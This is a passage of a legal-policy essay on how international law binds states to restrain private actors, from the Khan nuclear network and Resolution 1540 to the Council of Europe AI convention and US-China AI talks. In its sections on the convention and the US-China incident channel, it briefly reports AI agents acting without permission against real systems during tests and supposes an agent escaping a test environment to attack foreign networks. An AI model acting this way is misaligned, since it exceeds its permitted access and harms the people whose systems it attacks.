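Khan ran a state laboratory and sold some of its equipment, so he was not an ordinary private trader. Tahir told the police that Khan had spoken of two deliveries by air from Pakistan to Libya, one of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, in about 2001, and one of complete centrifuges in 2001 or 2002. Such cargo could hardly have left a guarded nuclear laboratory and passed through an airport without any official noticing. But this account is Tahir's memory of what Khan told him, and the origin of the gas was uncertain. The IAEA also had uncorroborated information pointing to North Korea, and IAEA (2008) listed the gas's origin among the questions that had needed further investigation.

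In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said the government had not authorised him. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. In 2008 Khan changed his account and said the army had known of a shipment to North Korea. No public evidence proves that Pakistan's leaders ordered the Libyan sales, but some officials probably knew of them or chose not to ask.

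Showing that Khan had disobeyed orders would not be enough to clear Pakistan under the law of state responsibility. Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles attributes an official's conduct to the state even when he exceeds his authority, provided he was acting in his official capacity. Pakistan could argue that Khan was selling for his own profit and so acting privately. Even if a tribunal rejected that argument, Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the sales could not put it in breach of the treaty and would not count as delegation.

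The evidence points to private evasion by the traders and workshops in party states. The Malaysian police believed that the governments of the middlemen's countries did not know what the goods were for. Malaysia also had an interest in that conclusion, but nothing in the shipment's documented history suggests that any of these governments ordered the parts.

### What the prosecutions achieved

Courts punished few people, most of them lightly. Pakistan confined Khan to his home until 2009 but never tried him. Malaysia detained Tahir under its internal security law from 2004 to 2008, also without trial. In South Africa, the engineers Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges pleaded guilty and received suspended sentences. A German court sentenced the engineer Gotthard Lerch to five and a half years in 2008, after an earlier trial collapsed.

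Urs Tinner, his brother and his father accepted a plea agreement in Switzerland in 2012. None of them had to return to prison because they had already spent enough time in custody. The Swiss government had destroyed many of the files in the case, and the Tinners said they had helped the CIA.

These cases helped investigators reconstruct the network and showed that a country with an export control law could at least bring charges, but they were much less useful as a deterrent. Malaysia, where SCOPE made the parts, had no export offence that prosecutors could charge the company with, regardless of what its managers knew.

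### Resolution 1540

The Security Council responded on 28 April 2004 with the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*. The paragraphs that oblige states to act against private proliferation are the first three:

- Paragraph 1 forbids all states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- Paragraph 2 requires all states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" prohibiting non-state actors from making, acquiring, transferring or using such weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing.
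- Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls over the weapons and related materials. Under paragraph 3(d), these include controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, checks on end users, and criminal or civil penalties.

Paragraph 2 mentions terrorist purposes "in particular" but also covers people who trade only for money. Paragraph 3(d) would have required Malaysia to control the export of the Libyan shipment and the Emirates to control its re-export. The aluminium might still have escaped these controls, because "related materials" means only items that treaties, multilateral arrangements or national lists already cover.

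These paragraphs bind states that never joined the NPT because those states are parties to the UN Charter. Under Article 25 of the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII lets the Council take binding measures against threats to international peace. The first three paragraphs begin with "Decides", which marks them as binding decisions, whereas the Council only "calls upon" states to develop control lists when necessary.

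The resolution does less to address delegation, because it defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the relevant activity. A contractor working for a government's own weapons programme would probably fall outside paragraphs 1 and 2. Arguably, a government cannot give lawful authority for something a treaty forbids it to do, but the resolution does not settle the point. The duty in paragraph 3 to control exports, however, is not limited to non-state actors.

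### The record since 2004

A committee of all the Council's members monitors the resolution. The Council asked states to submit a first report on their measures by October 2004. By August 2025, according to the United Nations, 185 states had done so and eight had not. Forty-eight states had national plans or priorities for carrying out the main provisions. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) adds that 157 states had named a contact point.

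These numbers are weaker evidence than the OPCW's count of chemical weapons laws, because a state can file a report without having passed any law. The committee completed its last comprehensive review in 2022 and must complete the next by December 2027. UNODA (2026) reported that the committee published its first reference guide on national export controls in the period before its March 2026 briefing to the Council. The guide is voluntary, and it appeared more than two decades after the Council made such controls compulsory.

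New export control laws in the countries Khan's network used are better evidence that the resolution had an effect. Pakistan passed its act in September 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. American pressure also played a part, so the resolution was not the only cause.

Many governments objected that the Council's 15 members were making permanent law for every state, while the five with vetoes kept their own nuclear weapons. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, recalls that the resolution "was not easily adopted" and that the Council held an open debate six days before the vote. In that debate, India, which is outside the NPT, warned the Council against acting as a legislature. Supporters replied that traders were already exploiting the gap and that a new treaty would take years and bind only the states that joined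 it. The resolution lets states legislate under their own procedures and leaves existing treaty rights unchanged. All 15 members, including Pakistan, voted for it, according to the meeting record of the UN Security Council (2004). Because the vote was unanimous, the charge that a few powers forced the resolution through the Council does not hold, but most states still had no vote on it.

A small state with few customs officers has the same duties as Germany. The resolution invites richer states to help, and the United Nations counted 33 requests for assistance from 24 states. But the committee had only six of its nine experts in March 2026. Russia insists that the committee direct the experts strictly, while the United States wants less oversight. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* says that "unwarranted objections" have kept the experts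 away from outreach events.

The resolution sets no penalty for a state with weak laws, and "appropriate effective" is vague enough for most governments to claim compliance. The Council said it might take further decisions, and it can impose sanctions under Chapter VII. But it is reluctant to punish a government over a poor customs law, so the committee relies on advice and reporting. Stricter wording might have produced better laws, but it would have made a unanimous vote less likely.

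In the test case, suppose the developer cannot get a licence to buy enough AI chips and orders them through a trading company in a country without export controls. A resolution modelled on paragraph 3(d) would oblige that country to control re-export and check the end user, whether or not it had joined the AI treaty. Advanced chips should be easier to list than aluminium tubes, since few companies make them, and Baker discusses ways to detect chips on their way to undeclared locations. The list would still need updating, and Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group that decides by consensus. To pass, the resolution would need nine votes in the Council and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Resolution 1540 required little of these five, because they kept their own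 weapons and wanted to keep others from getting them. Limits on frontier training, however, would restrain leading American and Chinese companies, and China is unlikely to help make American chip controls universal when they are aimed at it. A resolution against supplying chips to terrorists and criminals would have a better chance. But if it copied Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, a developer with a government licence to train could argue that the ban did not cover it.

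## The World Court's climate opinion and the duty to restrain companies

Customary law may already require states to restrain AI companies, even without a new treaty. The relevant rule requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm others. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, often called the World Court, applied this rule to greenhouse gases and held that states must regulate private emitters as well as public ones (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). Much of the court's reasoning would also apply to AI, but some of it depends on features of climate change that AI does not share.

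### Due diligence before the climate opinion

The rule began with a case about a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes crossed the border and damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. It held Canada responsible for the smelter even though a private company owned it.

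In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment it held Albania responsible, because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. The Court held that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states.

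*Pulp Mills*, decided in 2010, brought the rule closer to ordinary business regulation. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them, one of which a Finnish company built and ran. The Court said due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and to show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". The state must also assess an industrial project's effects beforehand if the project may do significant harm across a border. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform Argentina before authorising the mills. But Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution, so the mill already running could stay open.

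The duty is one of effort. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court held that a state with a duty to prevent harm must "employ all means reasonably available", but need not succeed. How much it must do depends partly on how much it can influence the people concerned, and a government can usually greatly influence a company incorporated under its laws. The 2011 seabed opinion applied the same standard to states that sponsor mining companies.

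### A company's emissions and its government's failure to regulate

The UN General Assembly had asked the Court what states must do to protect the climate, and what legal consequences they face if they fail. Some governments argued that they could not be responsible for private emissions, because a company's conduct is not attributable to the state. The Court answered that the question of attributing private conduct does not arise, because states have their own duty to regulate private actors. A state that breaches this duty is responsible for its own "failure to exercise regulatory due diligence".

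Suppose a private power company burns coal without any limit on its emissions. Burning the coal is the company's act, and the Court was clear that emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself the international wrong. But if the home state has never limited such emissions, or does not enforce its limits, the omission is the state's own conduct and may breach its duty. A claimant does not have to prove that the government instructed or controlled the company. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States instructed or controlled the contras for their own violations to count as American conduct.

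A state's support for a company can also count against the state. According to the United Nations text, a state's failure to take appropriate action, "including through" fossil fuel exploration licences and subsidies, may be a wrongful act. The Court did not hold that every licence or subsidy is unlawful. But a government that pays a company to do something dangerous cannot avoid the question of its own responsibility by pointing out that the company is private.

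### What diligence requires

The Court described several things that a diligent state does:

- It maintains a national system of laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that covers public and private operators, and it monitors whether they comply.
- It actively seeks the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is.
- It uses readily available technology to reduce the risk, with caution if that technology brings dangers of its own.
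- It takes account of current international standards, including non-binding ones.
- It takes precautions against plausible risks without waiting for full scientific certainty.
- It assesses risks in advance, and for the climate it should assess particularly significant projects individually.
- It notifies and consults other states in good faith when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and they need to work out together how to prevent it.

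The more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do. Rich states with capable administrations must do more than poor ones, although no state is exempt. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent".

If the same duty applied to AI, a government would have to know which companies were planning very large training runs, employ people who could judge the risks, and have the legal power to intervene. Voluntary safety standards could also gain some legal weight, because a court might use them to decide what a careful government would have done.

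### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues wrote their article in March 2025, four months before the Court gave its opinion. Their argument has five steps.

1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction, and although nobody can measure the probability, it is not zero.
2. International law requires precaution against grave and irreversible threats, even when the science is uncertain, and this applies beyond environmental law.
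3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives, including threats that private companies create.
4. Precaution is part of that obligation, so uncertainty about AI does not excuse inaction.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI, whoever carries it out.

Druzin and colleagues accept that human rights law does not yet impose direct legal duties on companies. They rely instead on the state's duty to protect people from companies, which has good legal support. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate dangerous activities, such as running a waste tip or a reservoir near people's homes. The rules must cover licensing, operation, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues infer that AI development needs a legal framework too, but do not say what form it should take.

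### How much evidence of danger

The climate opinion strengthens the case for precaution. The Court agreed with the 2011 seabed opinion that a state is not diligent if it disregards plausible indications of risk. It also held that a risk's probability and severity must be considered together. Under that approach, even a small chance of extinction could be a serious risk. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers surveyed thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

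But the Court had more than a small chance of harm to rely on. It had the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and described the climate risk as "indisputably established". This was one of its reasons for making the standard stringent. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists have reached no such consensus about the risk of extinction from AI. A government could accept a precautionary duty but maintain that, on present evidence, it need only investigate and monitor.

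It is also unclear how far precaution applies outside environmental law. The article cites treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, trade rules on food safety, and European Union case law on public health. But the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body observed in 1998 that, at least outside environmental law, the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". Some lawyers also think the principle allows states to regulate but does not oblige them to. The climate opinion weakens that view by making precaution a guide to what a customary duty requires. But that duty was to prevent harm to the environment, which an AI system that broke into another country's banks would not cause.

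*Corfu Channel* could fill part of this gap, because it covers any act contrary to another state's rights. It would apply fairly well to a government that knowingly let criminals on its territory use a model to attack foreign hospitals. It applies much less well to a training run, because the developer has not yet violated anyone's rights and the government may not know whether the model will be dangerous.

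The right to life also covers harms that aren't environmental, but the standard of evidence varies. When someone complains that the police failed to protect a particular person, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, refers more broadly to reasonably foreseeable threats. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, which Torres Strait Islanders brought over rising seas, the Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent. However, the Committee found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islanders. A government could similarly argue that there is still time to protect people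 from AI.

Opponents of regulation also object that AI's benefits are certain while its existential danger is speculative. The article replies that international law calls for "cost-effective measures", which means reducing a risk as cheaply as possible, without first proving that the benefits of doing so exceed the costs. It adds that Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. These are good answers to the claim that states should wait, but they do not show that a ban is the cost-effective measure.

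### Whether the harm must cross a border

The Court held that the duty to prevent harm applies to global environmental concerns, even if the harm comes from many states and companies together. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border damage, such as the fumes from Trail. An AI developer's home state would therefore struggle to argue that a danger to the whole world falls outside the duty because it has no particular victim across the border.

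Human rights treaties raise a different problem, because a state owes their protections mainly to people in its territory or under its jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which accepted in 2017 that a state can be responsible for harm that activities on its territory cause to people abroad. The European Court took a narrower view in 2024, when it refused to hear climate claims that young people in Portugal brought against other European countries. The World Court did not settle when a state exercises jurisdiction abroad.

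The territorial limit may matter less for extinction, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the home state's own residents, whose lives the state certainly has to protect. The limit would mainly affect who could sue, and lesser disasters whose victims all lived elsewhere.

### Who could bring a claim

The Court held that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole, so any state may object to a breach of the customary duty. An uninjured state can demand that the breach stop and that the victims receive reparation, but cannot claim reparation for itself. On the same principle, a country with no AI industry could object to another's failure to supervise a frontier developer. But the Court based its conclusion on the common interest in shared resources such as the atmosphere, so a claimant would have to persuade judges that protection from dangerous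 AI is a common interest of the same kind.

The claimant would also need a court with jurisdiction. The World Court can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Individuals cannot bring complaints against either country to the Human Rights Committee, because neither has accepted the procedure that allows them.

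Litigation has better prospects in Europe, where the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 in favour of an association of older Swiss women, finding that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. A similar case might force a European government to regulate its own AI developers, but the ruling would not apply to a laboratory in California.

Timing would be another difficulty, because compensation requires damage and "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the state's breach and that damage, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. A claimant would therefore want a court order before any disaster. The climate opinion helps, because the Court held that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not it causes harm, and may have to revoke the measures that constitute the breach. But in the Bosnian case the Court held that a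 state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs, and a government might argue the same about an AI disaster. A claimant would be safer arguing that the government had not assessed the risk, since that failure is complete once the project goes ahead without an assessment.

### How little might be enough

The climate opinion does not bind any state, but the law firm Slaughter and May considers it highly persuasive, and likely to be particularly influential because all fifteen judges adopted it. The Court set out a general framework and did not decide whether any particular state had breached its duties.

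Even a binding judgment would leave governments considerable freedom. They would have to make good-faith efforts towards collective action but would not have to conclude a treaty, and they could largely decide what a risk assessment must contain. In climate law, the Paris Agreement narrows this freedom by setting a temperature goal that a court can use to judge whether a state's efforts are adequate. States have not agreed on any comparable limit for AI capabilities.

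A court could reasonably find against a government that had no rules for frontier developers and refused to look at the evidence of risk. It would have much more trouble finding against one that required safety tests, reports and an emergency plan, reviewed them competently, and then let the developer continue. The second government might be making a terrible mistake, but it could still have acted diligently.

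Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that states should not authorise AI products for the market until developers fully understand the potential harm, including the existential threat. They concede that this shift in the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the Court declined to make such a shift in *Pulp Mills*.

In the test case, the home state could face criticism even without an AI treaty if it knew about the planned training run and did nothing. Customary law arguably requires it to find out what the developer intends, have the risk assessed, keep the power to intervene, and consult other states if the danger is serious. It could not excuse itself by saying the company was paying for its own chips, and giving the company a grant would make its position worse. But customary law contains no compute threshold, so a government that supervised the run carefully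 could probably let it finish. A treaty would supply the threshold, and a party that enforced it in good faith would have strong evidence of diligence. If the developer moved to a state outside the treaty, the threshold would not bind that state. But by analogy with the climate opinion, if that state refused to cooperate with the parties, it would have to show that its own policies met the customary duty.

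## The international agreements on AI that exist and what they ask of companies

Only one treaty deals with AI in general, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Human rights treaties mainly restrain governments, and the negotiators largely left each party to decide how far this one should also cover business.

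### Contractors, other companies and the party's choice

Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to AI activities of public authorities and of "private actors acting on their behalf". The explanatory report published with the treaty shows what the drafters had in mind, though it is not an authoritative interpretation (Council of Europe, 2024). It applies the phrase to work under a contract with a public authority, public procurement, and tasks that an authority delegates to a company or directs it to perform. A government therefore cannot avoid the convention by outsourcing. The rule is also wider than the general law of attribution, because an ordinary service contract is enough, without proof that the state controlled the company's operations.

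For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare how it will do this. It can either extend the convention's main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, to private actors or take "other appropriate measures".

Suppose a firm runs software that rates how trustworthy people are, both for a welfare office and for a bank. A state party must apply the whole convention to the firm's work for the welfare office. Its obligations regarding the same software at the bank depend on the declaration it made.

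A party that applies the main obligations to private actors must adopt measures on transparency, oversight and accountability, and let people whose rights an AI system has violated complain to an authority. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with documentation and, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use and after any significant modification. Companies would meet these duties through national law.

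Other appropriate measures can be much lighter. According to the explanatory report, they may be administrative or voluntary and do not necessarily require new legislation, so a party could rely partly on a code of conduct that firms agree to follow. The party must still act, since the report explains that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it. It also cannot use the option to limit its existing human rights obligations, including any duty to protect people from dangerous companies. The drafters expected parties that chose lighter measures to develop their approach over time. But a party may amend its declaration whenever it likes, and nothing in Article 3 stops it from moving to lighter measures later.

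### Security, defence and unreleased models

Exclusions for national security and national defence narrow the convention further. A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security interests, although these must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. This exclusion depends on the activity's purpose rather than on who carries it out, so it can cover a company working for an intelligence agency. If the company also sells the same model to hospitals, the convention still covers those sales. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether.

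The exclusion for research and development matters most to a frontier developer. Article 3 exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run therefore normally falls outside the convention while it is under way. The explanatory report adds that once a developer makes the system available, it should in principle comply, including in its design and development. That gives the developer a reason to keep proper records from the start, but it does not let other parties object to the run before it finishes.

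The convention does not specify whether internal deployment makes a system "available for use". A company might give a new model to a thousand of its own engineers for a year without offering it to any customer. A party could reasonably conclude that the model is in use because people are relying on it, but the developer could answer that employees trying out an unreleased product are still doing research. Article 3 would have been a good place to settle this.

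The exception for testing has become more important since the drafters wrote it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Tests of that kind could plainly interfere with somebody's rights, so a party would have good grounds to treat them as covered by the exception. Extending the exception to the earlier training would be harder.

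Article 25 requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks to human rights, including risks that arise in research or in the private sector. The research exclusion expressly leaves this duty in place. A government that learned of an alarming result in a company's laboratory might therefore have to share it with the other parties, but Article 25 does not require the company to tell the government.

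### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, it had 21 signatories and only the European Union had ratified it, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. The Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). No one else appears to have ratified it by early December.

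The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and the European Union. No EU member state has signed separately, so a Council of Europe leaflet that lists all the G7 members as signatories is correct only if the EU's signature counts for France, Germany and Italy.

Article 30 requires five ratifications for the convention to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The Union is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Unless EU countries sign for themselves, the three must come from fifteen other members, including Britain, Norway, Ukraine and San Marino. The convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification. If four more signatories ratified in December 2026, that date would be 1 April 2027.

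China took no part in the negotiations and cannot join yet. Under Article 31, a state outside the Council of Europe that did not help draft the convention may join only after it enters into force, and only if all the parties agree to invite it. Eleven non-member states helped draft it, but Schwab and colleagues note that none were in Africa, South or Southeast Asia, or the East Asian mainland.

Three signatories have declared how they will treat private actors:

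- Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to them.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures.
- The European Union will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, through its AI Act and possibly other EU law.

The Union's list does not mention training or developing a model. The European Commission (2025) described a draft declaration that had "putting into service" where the final text has "making available". In the AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use, so the change may slightly weaken the argument that the declaration covers internal deployment, though the word "using" could still cover it.

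The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have not made a declaration and can wait until they ratify to do so. Until then, nobody knows which rules their companies would face.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news analysis, offers two explanations for the delay. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new national rules, while signing requires much less and still earns a government credit for supporting human rights. The article cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but so far mostly signals support.

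Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would begin work once the convention was in force. It could recommend how to interpret the text, and over time its recommendations might create shared expectations about what vague phrases require. It would not be a court and could not impose penalties. Parties would report on their measures within two years of joining and would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A party that disliked the results could leave with three to four months' notice.

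### How the private sector became optional

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from documents and interviews. Participants in a 2021 consultation broadly supported a binding treaty but already disagreed about whether it should regulate business directly. Some respondents, particularly companies and technical experts, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation.

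The United States and the European Commission dominated the talks that followed. American officials wanted a treaty among democracies on responsible government use of AI. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. The administration did not want to promise rules for business that Congress might never pass, so it pressed for general principles and a focus on public-sector uses. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported its push for flexibility on private-sector obligations.

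The Commission was in a different position because the Union was preparing its own AI law. It slowed the negotiations until member states gave it a mandate in November 2022, and serious bargaining began only the following spring. European officials knew that companies in the Union would have to follow the AI Act whatever the convention required, so they could accept a flexible text in return for wider membership. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members also preferred broad participation to a more ambitious treaty that few countries would join.

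The case for the compromise is fairly strong. The United States, where many of the most important companies are based, might have rejected a treaty that covered all companies equally. The compromise at least brought other private actors under a binding duty, with a public declaration that other parties could criticise, and it let each government promise only what it could deliver under its own law. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's origin in the Council of Europe affected how it includes public authorities and private actors.

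Critics objected that the optional part covers the companies that build most AI. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the draft but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by CAIDP, which campaigns on AI policy, calls this a potentially significant loophole. Hoxtell reports that groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now warned of a declaration of principles with little binding force, and pressed for independent oversight and explicit bans on unacceptable uses.

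Hoxtell concludes that exemptions for most private activity and for national security will probably limit the convention's effectiveness. The word "exemptions" slightly overstates the private sector's freedom, because Article 3 obliges every party to address risks from private activity. But a party can meet that obligation with voluntary measures, so if it wants to leave its companies alone, the effect may be close to an exemption.

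The compromise also has not yet brought the broad membership that was supposed to justify it. More than two years after signing, the United States has not ratified the treaty. In November 2026, VOA, the American public broadcaster, reported that President Trump had said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. If the United States never joins, the Europeans will have weakened the text to accommodate it without gaining its membership.

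### A ban on uses and the missing limit on capability

No provision of the convention limits how capable an AI system may be. The convention addresses activities that might interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its explanatory report states that the convention is not intended to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such".

Article 16(4) comes closest to a ban. Each party must assess whether "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with those values need a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures. A government could carry out this assessment in good faith and ban nothing. It could also, for example, forbid police to scan every face in a crowd while leaving companies free to build better face-recognition software.

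The other duties in Article 16 might support a capability limit. A party must adopt measures to prevent risks to human rights, including the right to life, taking account of the severity and probability of those risks. If a training run created a serious danger of mass death, a party might have to prevent it. But the research exclusion would probably apply to the run, and a party that had chosen other appropriate measures could deny that Article 16 covered the company.

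Article 22 of the convention allows a party to give people more protection than the convention requires, so a party could outlaw training above a threshold on its own. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and a protocol on frontier models could be one of them. Amending the convention would be harder, because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

AI rules commonly regulate uses. Schwab and colleagues examined rules, guidance and strategies in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They found that prohibitions addressed what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A rule about use generally takes effect only after somebody has misused the system, and by then a company may already have trained and sold it.

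### Autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It has a short general treaty and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a group of government experts that first met in 2017. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

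The 2025 versions of the group's working draft, called the rolling text, described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and attack it without a person intervening in those tasks. Their rules were for states and covered compliance with the law of war, human judgement and control, and legal review of new weapons. They did not create separate duties for private firms or, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, require states to make private development a crime.

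Stricter rules on autonomy would still have some effect on private arms manufacturers. International law already requires many states to check the legality of a new weapon when they study, develop, acquire or adopt it, so stricter rules would make some designs impossible to sell to a careful army. But a company that built a prototype with its own money might face no review until a government showed interest. A firm that made only the image-recognition model inside a drone would be even further from review, because its software is not a weapon until somebody combines it with one. In 2019 the parties to the convention also endorsed the principle that measures under it should not "hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses" of autonomous technology, which protects developers of general models.

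Earlier weapons agreements show that a new protocol could go further but need not. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids parties to use such weapons or transfer them to any state or non-state entity. It does not mention development or production, so a company can build one without anyone breaching the protocol. The amended protocol on mines requires parties to prevent and suppress violations by persons under their jurisdiction, but it specifically requires criminal penalties only for wilfully killing or seriously injuring civilians in connection with a conflict.

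Many governments thought the amended mines protocol too weak and negotiated the Mine Ban Convention of 1997 outside the consensus system. That convention forbids developing and producing anti-personnel mines, and requires each party to prevent and suppress the same acts by private persons, with criminal penalties. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same route. The resulting treaty would probably restrain companies more effectively, though perhaps not those that supply the largest armies.

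The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. But the November 2026 review conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, the Los Angeles Times reported. Until states adopt an agreement, even the duties that the drafts set out for governments are only proposals, and arms companies remain subject to existing national law and the general law of war.

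### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China host most frontier developers, so an agreement between them could matter more than a treaty with a hundred other parties. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

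Neither step limits what a company may train, though talking is useful. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which helped them avoid misunderstandings but did not remove any missiles. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment and began attacking foreign networks, the home government could warn the other side only after it found out, and the company might be the first to notice. The channel's usefulness would therefore depend heavily on national reporting duties. American companies' promises at the time were in a separate, voluntary accord with the White House, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*.

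Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC economic summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

An unwritten promise can bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat orally in 1919. But the Court had a record of what the minister said, whereas the public knows the Shenzhen understanding only through one American official's description, which does not show whether either president meant to accept a legal obligation. By contrast, the White House published a written account when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans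 should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also unclear what "involved" requires in the Shenzhen understanding. An officer who examines the evidence for an hour is involved in a strike, but so, arguably, is one who automatically approves every strike a computer recommends.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He agreed that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. His concern is with how armed forces use AI, which is also what the understanding covers. A company could build a model able to plan and direct an entire air campaign without human help, and neither government would have broken the understanding, because it would apply only when an army used the model. Military buyers might ask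 for software that waits for an officer's approval, but the developer could add that feature without making the underlying model less capable.

None of these agreements would stop the oversized training run in the test case, so the developer would not need to move abroad. Even if the Council of Europe's convention were in force and the home state had joined, the run would normally fall under the research exclusion. If the developer later released the model, a home state that had made Norway's choice would have to apply rules on risk, documentation and testing, while one that had made Ukraine's choice could rely on lighter measures. Neither choice includes a compute threshold. A grant and a contract to buy access would bring at least the contracted work under the full convention, though probably not if the buyer was the defence ministry. The talks on autonomous weapons have produced no rule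 that the run would break, and the 2025 drafts would not have covered a general model that nobody had built into a weapon. According to Bessent's account, if the home state were the United States or China, its army would have to keep a person involved when using the model for military decisions. If something went wrong and the developer told its government, the government might send a warning through the incident channel.

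## Draft treaties against superintelligence, read clause by clause

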